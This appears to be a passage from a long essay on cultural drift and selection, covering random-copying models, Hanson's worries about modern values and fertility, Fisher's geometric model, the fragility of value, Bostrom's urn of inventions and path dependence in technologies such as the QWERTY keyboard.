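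Carlsmith thinks such worries are clearest when understood as the claim that good values may be a competitive disadvantage even after engineers have learned to make AI systems do what people want. The loss of human jobs wouldn't by itself produce the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because people might still own the machines and vote. Their argument works only if ownership and votes stop protecting people once nobody needs their labour. Pensioners are some evidence against this, since many democracies treat them generously although they no longer work. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and no society has yet had to protect a whole population whose labour it didn't need.

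## Random change in values when selection is weak

People who dispute whether good values lose out assume that selection is strong enough to determine which values survive. When competitors are few and differ only slightly, chance can determine this instead.

### Copying in a small population

Suppose ten cultures each have a different rule about when people may marry. Occasionally one culture collapses, and settlers from another take over its land and bring their own rule. If nobody invents a new rule, only one of the original ten will eventually remain, because a rule that has vanished can't come back. If no rule has any advantage, each has a 1/10 chance of being the one that remains, or 1/*N* with *N* cultures.

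Now suppose that one rule makes a culture 2 per cent less likely than each of the others to send out settlers. Whenever the number of cultures with that rule changes, it is *g* = 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. The chance that the rule spreads from one culture to all *N* is then

P = 1 / (1 + g + g² + … + g^(N−1))

If *g* is 1, this is just 1/*N*. The results for slightly harmful and slightly helpful rules are:

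| Effect on a culture's chance of spreading | Chance of takeover among 10 cultures | Chance of takeover among 1,000 cultures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% worse | 9.1% | 1 in 29 billion |
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2% better | 10.9% | 2% |

The harmful rule does almost as well as a neutral one among ten cultures, but has practically no chance among a thousand. As a rule of thumb, chance dominates when the number of cultures times the size of the advantage or disadvantage is well below 1, and selection dominates when it is well above 1. Here the products are 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and 1,000 × 0.02 = 20.

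A thousand cultures also come up with more new rules than ten do. If each culture invents one slightly harmful rule and one slightly helpful rule every thousand years, ten cultures will invent ten of each in that time, and about 0.9 of the harmful ones and 1.1 of the helpful ones will eventually take over. A thousand cultures will invent a thousand of each, and about 20 of the helpful ones and essentially none of the harmful ones will take over. So a world with few cultures could accumulate harmful rules nearly as fast as helpful ones.

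Real cultures fit this model only loosely. They have no sharp borders, they differ greatly in size and influence, and they can borrow single habits from each other without being replaced. The right value of *N* also depends on the habit, because people can change their diets individually, but a change in a country's marriage law applies to everyone at once.

The model also depends on cultures dying out. If each of ten cultures lasted 500 years on average, a neutral rule that spread to all ten would typically take about 4,500 years to do so. Many modern values have changed within a lifetime, so the random loss of whole cultures can't be the main cause. Most of the change must have happened inside cultures, as people changed their minds or grew up to disagree with their parents.

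### Names, pots and patents

The same model applies to people copying each other within a culture. Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, found that American baby names in each decade of the twentieth century fitted a model in which parents copy names at random. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, extended the test to pottery and patents. In their simulation, each new individual usually copies a randomly chosen individual from the previous step, but occasionally invents a new variant. After a thousand steps, a few variants are extremely popular and many are rare, although none was better than another.

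The share of variants that reach popularity *v* is roughly proportional to 1/*v*^α. If α is 2, variants ten times as popular are about a hundredth as common. In a sample of 6.3 million Americans from the 1990 census, α was 1.93 for women's names and 1.73 for men's.

The model also predicts that α will be higher where people invent more. The census sample contained 4,275 women's names but only 1,219 men's, and from these counts Bentley and colleagues predicted that α would differ by 0.13 between women's and men's names. The difference was 0.14 in the decade-by-decade lists but 0.20 in the census itself. The pottery came from a German valley where farmers lived in at least 160 houses over about 400 years, starting around 5300 BC. The number of decorative motifs in use rose and fell with the number of occupied houses, as random copying predicts.

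Bentley and colleagues treated each citation of an earlier patent as an act of copying and again found the expected pattern. But patents differ a great deal in how useful they are, and inventors presumably cite some of them because they are useful. If the pattern appears even there, it can't be good evidence that people are indifferent between the options.

Selection can produce the same pattern in several ways. Whenever popular things attract more copying, a few will become huge, whatever first made them popular. Brief advantages can also produce it. For example, a film star might make one name more popular this year, and a footballer might do the same for another next year. Each rise has a cause, but if such causes affect different names unpredictably, the overall distribution will look much as it would under random copying.

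Tests that follow each item over time are more demanding. In 2022 Mitchell Newberry and Joshua Plotkin found that rare American names tend to spread and very common ones to decline, which suggests that many parents avoid names that are too popular. In *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (2004), Herzog, Bentley and Hahn found that random copying fitted fifty years of American dog ownership well, except for large swings in a few breeds.

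One name or pottery motif is about as good as another, and Hahn and Bentley proposed random copying as a baseline for such items. Norms about slavery or childbearing, by contrast, have serious consequences. The studies still show that something can become a thousand times more popular than its rivals for no particular reason, so popularity alone is poor evidence that a norm is better.

### Hanson's argument that culture has come loose from selection

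Robin Hanson thinks that selection no longer has much control over the values of modern societies. He made this argument in an April 2024 essay, and his index *My Culture Posts* lists more than fifty posts on the subject up to February 2025. *Our Big Oops* (2025), a compact version, starts from the idea that humans succeed mainly by copying each other, and that competition between cultures used to weed out harmful habits. By "culture" Hanson means only the norms, values and marks of status that a person can't easily change alone. He thinks technology and business practice, which small groups can vary freely, are still evolving well.

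Hanson's first premise is that there are now far fewer distinct cultures. Three centuries ago the world had, by his estimate, hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. States merged these into a few hundred national cultures, whose elites now share a single world culture. The trend towards uniformity is plausible, but the numbers are rough. Many peasant villages belonged to the same church or empire and were much less independent than his count implies. People who live in the same city today can also differ more about religion and sex than neighbouring villages once did.

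The second premise is that selection has become weaker. Famine, disease or hostile neighbours were once likely to destroy a village that adopted a ruinous custom, whereas rich and peaceful nations hardly ever collapse. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson supports this by comparing nations to companies. He claims that most innovation in an industry comes from better companies replacing worse ones, not from individual companies improving. Managers have plenty of money and power to repair a company's culture, yet they usually fail. Nations have weaker managers than companies do, and better nations almost never replace worse ones.

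The analogy is useful but exaggerates the decay. Companies that survive their first ten years have usually been lucky as well as good, so some would do worse later even if their culture stayed the same. Nations can also abandon a failing system without dying out, as most eastern European countries did when they gave up communism around 1990.

Third, Hanson argues that everything changes faster now. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (2026), he says the world economy once took about a thousand years to double and now takes twenty. Values change faster too, because modern societies celebrate reformers. He thinks artists, philosophers and political activists envied the prestige scientists had won by innovating and began to innovate as well, though they mostly lacked the data to tell which changes would help a society last.

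His fourth premise, from *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, is that people copy abstract values less accurately than concrete practices. A child can copy a ritual exactly, but has to work out an abstract value such as fairness from what other people do, and different children will reach somewhat different conclusions. These errors might cancel out if everyone learned from many independent examples, but Hanson argues that people often learn from the same few films, songs and historical events, so they can all make the same errors. He concedes that abstract goals suit a fast-changing world, and that without them the problem might be even worse.

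How much these changes matter depends on how quickly errors build up. Suppose that random changes typically move a norm by 1 unit per generation, while selection removes a tenth of its distance from whatever setting best helps a society survive. The norm will then typically be about 2.3 units from that setting. If selection weakens and removes only a hundredth of the distance, the typical distance eventually rises to about 7 units, but this takes many centuries. After eight generations, or about 200 years, it is only 3.5. If instead the random changes double in size and selection stays as strong as before, the distance after 200 years is 4.3. If both happen, it is 5.9. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that faster random change would have moved modern values further than weaker selection.

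### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main example is fertility. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis suggesting that humanity as a whole has probably fallen below that level for the first time. Hanson expects the world's population to start shrinking in about thirty years, some decades earlier than the United Nations projects. He points out that healthy species don't normally decline in times of peace and plenty.

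He expects small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim, to replace the present world culture. Both have been doubling about every twenty years. There are roughly 400,000 Amish now, and at that rate there would be about 13 billion in 300 years. If they doubled only every forty years, there would be about 70 million. Such projections also assume that the group's habits stay the same. The Hutterites, Bostrom's example of a fertile community, have had much smaller families since the mid-twentieth century.

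*How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* gives two explanations for the decline, and Hanson thinks both are true. The first is that old habits have misfired in new conditions. People still want sex, status and security, but contraception separates sex from children, high status takes many years of education, and pensions replace the support of grown children. The second is that selection has weakened, so societies drop such habits more slowly and pick up new harmful ones. To estimate the size of this second effect, Hanson asked five AI chatbots how much faster a healthy process would correct the misfires. Their median answer was about 5.5 times, but this is very weak evidence because no data went into it.

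The fall in births doesn't look random, because it has happened in countries with very different religions and governments, including Iran, South Korea, Brazil and Italy. If norms about family size had changed by chance, some countries should have moved towards larger families. Hanson could answer that the elites of all these countries now share one culture, so they count as a single case. But French birth rates were already falling by about 1800, long before any such world culture existed. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the recent decline to modern conditions that make it cheap to have no children and expensive to have a third. That would explain why such different countries moved the same way.

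Weak selection explains why low fertility persists better than it explains why it began, though "weak" is a little misleading even for its persistence. A country with 1.4 children per woman shrinks by about a third each generation, while a group that doubles every twenty years more than doubles in the same time. Few traits in evolution have had such a large advantage. The effect takes centuries to show because the fertile groups start tiny, and it depends on how many of their children stay in them.

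Hanson's further claim, that innovation will slow to a stop once the population falls, is more doubtful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic assessment, notes that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, said his results were not a forecast. It also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, who think schools and research institutions now matter more than population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, but he accepts that cheap machines with human-level abilities could keep innovation going.

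### Whether the change is really drift

Critics have objected that changes with such clear patterns can't be drift. Hanson replied on The Jim Rutt Show that he uses "drift" for every change that neither selection nor a previously evolved response has produced, whether or not it is random. *Our Big Oops* therefore includes predictable changes as drift. Hanson thinks that farming societies trained people to work hard, obey and have many children. Once the pressure is gone, he thinks, these habits fade and people return to the ways of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less religion and war.

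This answer saves Hanson's argument but implies that some of the change is directional rather than random. If wealth and safety reliably bring out forager-like values, then any civilisation that became rich and safe would change in much the same way, and a world of a thousand independent cultures could undergo that change as easily as a world of ten. The arithmetic of small populations therefore supports only the random part of his case, and he doesn't say how large that part is.

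Another objection is that people changed their values for good reasons or because their circumstances changed. Contraception made strict rules about chastity less useful, and arguments as well as fashion helped the opponents of slavery. Hanson allows that people may have evolved ways of responding to wealth or crowding, which could make some changes sensible. But he distrusts the reasons people give, because the winners of any fight over values tell a flattering story about why they deserved to win. He also sees no reason to expect the winning values to be the ones that help a culture last. He thinks a thousand unchecked changes probably did harm overall, though he doesn't claim to know which ones were harmful.

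That is a fair warning about hindsight, but it doesn't show that reasons have no influence. People can notice that a policy has failed and drop it, and they can learn from a neighbour's disaster. Such correction is probably weakest for the values Hanson worries about, because their effects take generations to appear and people disagree about what would count as failure.

The economist Bryan Caplan is more optimistic than Hanson. According to one reader of Caplan's *Hanson-Caplan*, a conversation with Hanson, Caplan assumed that Western culture was winning because it was better. The reader thought this incompatible with Hanson's forecast that fertile religious groups would take over. Both economists could be right for a time, since converts and births are separate terms in Price's equation.

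### Maladaptive for whom?

In evolutionary theory, a habit is maladaptive if it makes those who have it less likely to survive and spread, but such a habit is not necessarily bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose perspective the decline is a problem. If the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection between cultures would be working normally. The losses that Hanson regrets, such as liberal freedoms, matter mainly to people who already hold liberal values.

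Hanson replied that this is part of his point. People value things about their culture that would disappear if a very different one replaced it, so they have reason to protect it, just as Romans who loved Roman culture had reason to prevent its fall. He recommends looking at one's culture from outside only because this reveals the threat. *Four Culture Fixes* lists democracy, gender equality, legal due process and open inquiry among the things that might be lost. He also argues that anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants must first make sure that those descendants will exist.

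So Hanson treats survival as a means of preserving values, not as the standard for judging a culture. But survival is not always necessary for that. The Quakers were never numerous, yet the opposition to slavery they championed early spread far beyond them. And survival would be worth little if it required giving up the value people wanted to save, as it might if gender equality itself lowered birth rates. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds something circular in Hanson's argument, because he wants to protect certain values from selection while blaming the neglect of selection for endangering them.

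His proposed remedies show the same tension. He admits that more poverty, war and disease might restore selection but would do terrible harm. He prefers to let profit-seeking companies run more of life, including governments, or to reward leaders according to market forecasts of how well their group will survive over the next century or two. Such forecasts might help a society last, but people would still have to decide which of their values it should preserve.

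### Selection without enough time

A simpler explanation for why modern values seem so free of selection is that technology changes too fast. As Assadi points out, even the best institutions have too little time to spread. A trait that starts at 10 per cent of the population with a 2 per cent growth advantage would need about 220 generations to become dominant. If new technology removes the advantage after two generations, the trait reaches only about 10.4 per cent. The next technology may favour a different trait. Even with thousands of rival societies, such short-lived advantages would largely cancel out, and which traits became common would depend a lot on luck.

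On this account, drift may be temporary, because rapid growth probably can't last. An economy that doubled every twenty years would be about a quadrillion times larger after a thousand years, and it is hard to see how the physical resources within reach could support that. Once technological change slowed, the same traits would stay advantageous long enough to spread, and small differences between societies would matter again.

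Hanson's explanation doesn't imply this. He blames the small number of cultures and the fact that they almost never die, and slower technology would change neither. He expects selection to return only if civilisation falls far enough to break up into rival societies that fight wars and suffer plagues. He thinks the civilisation that emerged could then repeat the cycle. For selection to return, Assadi's explanation requires only that growth slow down while societies still compete.

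## Whether a random change is more likely to do harm than good

One reason to share Hanson's suspicion of unchecked cultural change, even without examining any particular change, is a general argument that random changes to a complicated thing usually make it worse. The British statistician Ronald Fisher gave the clearest version in 1930, when he was trying to explain how living things adapt.

### Fisher's geometric model

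Fisher described an organism by *n* traits, such as the length of a bone or the thickness of a shell. Each trait has a best value, and the organism is at some distance *d* from the point where every trait has its best value. A mutation moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. The mutation is an improvement if it leaves the organism closer to the best point. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give Fisher's result for a large number of traits:

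P(improvement) ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The formula comes from simple geometry. If θ is the angle between the step and the direction of the best point, the square of the new distance is d² + r² − 2dr cos θ. This is smaller than d² only if cos θ is greater than r/(2d), so a longer step must point more directly at the best point. But with many traits, a random step is nearly at right angles to the direction of the best point, and cos θ is typically only about 1/√n above or below zero.

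Suppose 100 traits matter. If the step length *r* is a fifth of the distance *d* to the best point, the chance of improvement is 1 − Φ(1), or about 16 per cent. If *r* is a fiftieth of *d*, the chance is 1 − Φ(0.1), or about 46 per cent. With only two traits, even the longer step would help about 47 per cent of the time. A step more than twice as long as *d* never helps.

The number of traits matters because of side effects. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) explains that a mutation that improves a complex organism's most important trait also makes small changes to many others. Fisher concluded that complex adaptations must come from small steps. Later biologists qualified this, arguing that medium-sized steps contribute most because chance often eliminates very small improvements before they can spread.

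Many small random steps are likely to do harm if nothing removes the bad ones. A hundred random steps of 0.02*d* typically add up to a move of only 0.2*d*, because they partly cancel out. The chance of ending up closer to the best point still falls from 46 per cent after one step to 16 per cent after a hundred, and to less than one in a million after 2,500. But if selection or good judgement keeps the improvements and discards the rest, even a 16 per cent success rate yields an improvement about every six attempts. The model therefore supports Hanson's fear only where nothing corrects the mistakes.

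### How far the analogy goes

This model applies to civilisation only by analogy. Nobody has a list of a civilisation's traits or a common scale for measuring them, and people disagree about what the best state would be. According to *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, the model also assumes that there is a single best combination of traits and that a given mutation always moves the traits in the same way. Social changes don't work like that. A new tax, for example, has very different effects in a country with honest officials than in one without them.

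Fisher's model also doesn't specify how likely steps of each size are, as Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) note in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*. This matters a great deal for the analogy, since the two step lengths above gave such different answers.

In this model, *n* is roughly the number of independent ways to go wrong, which can be smaller than the number of traits. Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch (2024), in *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation*, estimated *n* at about 9 from the hatch rates of hybrid sunfish, though a sunfish has more than nine traits. With an *n* of 9 instead of 100, the longer step above would help 38 per cent of the time. If a civilisation's values tend to change together, as the Seshat measures of size and organisation do, the effective number could be quite small.

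The best state can also move, so keeping everything the same is not always the cautious choice. Contraception changed which rules about sex made sense, so a society that kept every rule unchanged could still have ended up further from the best set. Movement also changes the results in a biological model of adaptation. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, organisms with more traits adapt in larger steps when the best state moves but in smaller steps when it stays still.

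### Where one starts and how value falls off

A random step raises the average squared distance from the best point from d² to d² + r², wherever it starts. If the loss of value is proportional to squared distance, random change always does harm on average. But value might fall off differently. In *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes*, an organism's success follows a bell-shaped curve:

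W = W_max exp(−d² / 2ρ²)

Here *ρ* is the width of the peak. Far from the peak, the curve is almost flat, so a step away does very little harm and a lucky step towards it can do a lot of good.

The table uses four traits and random steps with a typical length of about one peak width:

| Distance from the peak, in widths | Value before, as a share of the maximum | Chance that the step helps | Average value after |
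|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 43% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 35% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 40% | 1.7% |

In the last row, the step does harm three times out of five, yet it raises the average value by more than half. Very small steps raise the average value whenever *d* is greater than ρ√n, which is two widths in this case. With a hundred traits, the threshold would be ten widths, and almost no value remains at that distance.

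The answer depends on the shape of the curve. Schneemann and colleagues describe one with a broad plateau and a steep drop at the edge. Small random changes do no harm in the middle of the plateau but can be disastrous near the edge.

Someone who thinks the world is already close to its best should therefore fear random change more than someone who thinks it is terrible. But to favor random change, the second person must also believe that things can't get much worse. This is true on the bell-shaped curve, which never falls below zero. If some futures are far worse than having no future at all, a terrible starting point is not enough to make a random change worth the risk.

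### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, made a stronger claim in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that human values have many dimensions and that losing just one could make the future worthless. His best example is boredom. A mind that had every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but not care whether it had really done either. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one dimension of value is essential in this way, but not that all of them are.

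He also rejected the hope that the missing values would come back by themselves, writing, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes." He argued that human boredom, for example, is a particular product of our evolution, and that most minds with other goals would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat whatever worked best.

These examples are much more extreme than ordinary drift, because each removes a value entirely and then gives a single mind control of everything. People whose values drift still inherit most of what their parents cared about, and they share the future with others who disagree. A society that cared 10 per cent less about novelty would probably just be slightly duller. The danger grows if someone with a small gap in their values gains enough power to remake the world exactly as they want it. But then the differences between people alive today could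 be dangerous too, so preserving present values wouldn't be enough.

### How narrow the target may be

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, make a related argument about futures that people would enjoy living in. They use gambles to compare how good futures are. A future is less than half as good as the best feasible one if a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of early extinction would be better than having that future for certain. They call a future "mostly great" if it is more than half as good as the best feasible one.

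Moorhouse and MacAskill then imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little animal suffering. They think this world might have lost most of the value it could have had, even though it sounds mostly great. Its people might have settled only one solar system when they could have filled many galaxies with good lives. They might own conscious computer programs as property, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that societies have often failed to notice enormous wrongs around them, including slavery.

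MacAskill's collection *Better Futures* (2025) reprints the essay with a simple model of how one flaw could destroy most of a future's value. In the model, value is the product of *N* independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each factor is equally likely to have any score between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5 however many factors there are, but the average value is 1/2^N. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, three-quarters of futures have a value below 0.034, and one in a thousand has a value above about 0.48. A future with six factors scoring 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78 but a value of only 0.021.

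A random change to that last future also usually does harm but helps on average. Giving one of the six factors, chosen at random, a new random score improves the future only about 22 per cent of the time. But the future's value more than triples on average, to about 0.07, because one time in six the new score replaces the 0.03. If all six scores had been 0.9, the same change would have reduced the value from 0.53 to an average of 0.30.

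The model illustrates how a single flaw can matter, but we can't use it to estimate how good the future will be. Dividing happiness into "joy" and "freedom from pain" would add a factor and halve the estimate without changing anything about the future. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* observes that with hundreds of factors, the average future would have almost none of the value of the best. The factors probably aren't independent either, since a society wise enough to get one right is more likely to get the others right. If five factors always had the same score, the average value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03.

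Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which moral theories would make the target wider. If value is proportional to the resources used well, a perfect society confined to our galaxy would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because people could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. A theory can avoid this by limiting how much value humanity can add. But if it counts good and bad things separately, devoting one part in 10²² of all resources to something bad could stop the future from being mostly great. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes the target wider, but it has an odd result: adding one good solar system to a universe where good and bad exactly balance could turn that universe from worthless to mostly great.

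Even if the target is that narrow, a change can miss it without doing harm. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value must be barren. It could be far better than the present world. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect an unguided future to miss most of its potential, but a weak reason to expect it to be worse than today.

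### Aiming at a narrow target

Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this example in a companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), to explain why a narrow target isn't necessarily unlikely to be hit. Natural selection also produced wings several times without aiming at anything, because flying helped animals survive. So a process can reach a narrow target if someone aims at it or if the process rewards it.

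The essay argues that most people are unlikely to come to aim at the same thing. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. They might disagree much more once they were rich enough to pursue their ultimate goals directly. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. This comparison assumes that reflection does not strongly tend to lead people to the same views. If some moral arguments are better than others, people who start with very different views could end up closer together.

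Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. One group might want a comfortable utopia in our own galaxy, while another might want as many happy lives as possible anywhere. The first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who valued only bliss and people who valued only wisdom might agree to create beings with both. Two groups that want to use the same resources to worship different gods are harder to satisfy. Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless someone who did care paid, and even a few threats carried out could destroy much of the value of the future.

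According to the essay, people are unlikely to reach the target without aiming at it. The world did become rich although hardly anyone was trying to enrich the whole world, because trade usually benefits both sides. But some good things, such as the welfare of animals or of people who don't yet exist, might benefit nobody who has any power.

MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. The figure is a personal judgement, but the change shows how much the future's expected value depends on whether people can steer it. In what Assadi defines as an evolutionary future, people might be unable to act on an aim even if they all shared it.

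### Is fear of random change a bias?

People may also fear change just because they are used to the way things are. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006), using human intelligence as their main example. If someone thinks that raising intelligence would be bad and that lowering it would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be about right. They might answer that evolution already found a good balance, or that any change would be risky. Otherwise, they probably prefer the present level just because it is the current one.

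Fisher's model suggests when it is reasonable to object to both a change and its opposite. With 100 traits, a random step one-fifth as long as the distance to the optimum (r/d = 0.2) and its opposite would both make things worse about 68 per cent of the time. If the step is one-fiftieth of that distance (r/d = 0.02), this happens only about 8 per cent of the time. A person can therefore oppose a large, arbitrary change and its opposite without thinking that the present is ideal, but objecting to every small change in both directions is much more suspicious.

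Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. A chemical in the water threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent treatment that raises it by the same amount. Years later, the chemical disappears, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless people undo the treatment. Anyone who would leave the treatment in place has a reason to think that higher intelligence would have been worth having even without the chemical.

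The test is less useful for values, because a change in values also changes the person judging it. Suppose the values of 1800 had turned into ours entirely by chance and someone now offered to restore the old ones. Most people would refuse, because they wouldn't want slavery back. But many people in 1800 might have wanted to prevent the change. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue, about moral progress, that people with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction.

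Not all fear of drift is bias. Someone who opposes slavery has a reason other than familiarity to prevent its return. But anyone who objects that "our values might change" also has to say which value might be lost and why it deserves protection.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

A society can't uninvent a weapon the way it can repeal a bad law. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

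Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this is partly luck. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. If anyone could have made them from common materials at home, some people would have used them, and cities might not have survived. The physicists who first split the atom could not have known how hard the weapons would be to make.

Even a very small share of black balls matters if the draws continue. If one invention in a thousand is a black ball, the chance of getting none in a thousand draws is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. In Fisher's model, too, a society can progress by discarding its failures only if it survives them. If 16 per cent of its attempts are improvements, it needs about 625 attempts to make a hundred improvements. If one attempt in a thousand is fatal, it has a 47 per cent chance of destroying itself within those 625 attempts.

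We can infer little about the real share of black balls from our survival so far. If 3 balls in every thousand were black, a run of a thousand safe draws would still happen 5 per cent of the time. Also, as with the record of evolution, only survivors can look back at the past draws.

The main objection to the urn analogy is that an invention's danger depends on what else people have invented and on who can use it, whereas the balls in the urn are drawn separately and have fixed colours. A cheap way to make a deadly virus would be much less dangerous in a world that already had excellent vaccines and air filters. Researchers can sometimes develop the protection first, as with the seatbelt in Dafoe's example.

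Bostrom's own hypothesis implies that the colour of a ball depends partly on institutions. He says that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible damage, no world authority can solve global problems, and at least a few people would use a destructive technology even if it badly harmed them too. The remedies he considers include far more effective policing and global government, which would bring back the dangers of central control.

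The objection makes the urn a poor basis for estimating the risk, but irreversibility remains a problem. Protection only helps if it arrives in time, and someone has to foresee the danger to know what to develop first. Halting research wouldn't be safe either, because society would also give up inventions that might protect it from dangers it already faces.

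## How early accidents fix later paths

Societies can get stuck with harmless inventions as well as dangerous ones, because each choice changes which choices make sense next. A small early accident can therefore matter more than a large one later.

### The Pólya urn

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple process of this kind. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw has a 2/3 chance of being red. If that draw is red too, the chance rises to 3/4.

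The probability of drawing two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are just as likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. All possible numbers of reds remain equally likely however many draws are made. After 98 draws, when the urn holds 100 balls, it is as likely to contain 1 red ball as 50 or 99. By contrast, 98 tosses of a fair coin usually give between 40 and 58 heads.

| Red balls | Blue balls | Chance that red has the larger share in the long run |
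|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 7 | 3 | 91% |
| 70 | 30 | over 99.99% |

The rule is the same at every draw, but each new ball changes the mix less as the urn fills. A new ball is a third of the total when the urn holds only three. When the urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue, another red raises the red share only from 70 to 70.3 per cent. At that point, the final red share has about a 95 per cent chance of lying between 61 and 79 per cent. The result is therefore unpredictable at the start but can be predicted fairly closely after a hundred balls.

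In Pólya's urn, both colours keep a lasting share of the balls. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, compared the spread of typewriter keyboards to a stronger version, in which one colour eventually makes up nearly the whole urn. This happens, for example, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With two reds and one blue, the chance of drawing red is 4/5. If a red is drawn and another red is added, the chance rises to 9/10.

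### Two technologies and a line of buyers

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) how sensible choices could have a similar result. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Each technology improves as more people use it.

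Douglas Puffert illustrates this model with numbers in *Path Dependence*. At the start, a buyer who prefers A gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and a buyer who prefers B gets the reverse. Every earlier sale of a technology adds 0.1 to what the next buyer gets from it. At first, everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each sale, as if decided by a coin toss. But once A leads by more than 20 sales, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone buys A from then on.

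On average, it takes 21², or 441, sales for one technology to get 21 ahead. Until then, either technology can still win, but the one in the lead is more likely to. If A leads by 10, for example, its chance of winning is (21 + 10)/42, or 74 per cent.

A better technology has an advantage in this race but can still lose. Suppose B gives the people who prefer A only 6 at first, instead of 8. B then needs a lead of more than 40 to win them over, while A still needs a lead of more than 20 to win over the others. A is now better for the buyers as a whole, but it wins only 41/(41 + 21), or about 66 per cent, of the time.

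Early accidents fix later paths only if a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur contrasts this with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. In that case, whichever technology falls behind becomes the better buy, and market shares even out whichever came first.

### The QWERTY keyboard

David's example became the most famous case of path dependence. In the 1870s, Christopher Sholes's typewriter had metal typebars that swung up to the paper and often jammed. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jamming, which led to a layout close to modern QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival makers soon built typewriters without typebars.

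David thinks touch typing decided the contest. From the late 1880s, instructors taught it on the QWERTY layout. This gave offices a reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Typists could not easily unlearn years of practice, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

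David concluded that the typewriter industry had settled too early on the wrong system. He cited wartime US Navy experiments with the Dvorak keyboard, which was patented in 1932. According to him, typists who switched gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. A Navy trial of the Dvorak keyboard reportedly raised production by about 74 per cent, but August Dvorak, who designed the keyboard, was the Navy's efficiency expert at the time (Library of Congress, 2023). The US government ran another test in 1956 and kept QWERTY. Typists in that test needed more than a hundred hours of training to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard, and typists given extra practice on QWERTY then improved more than they did.

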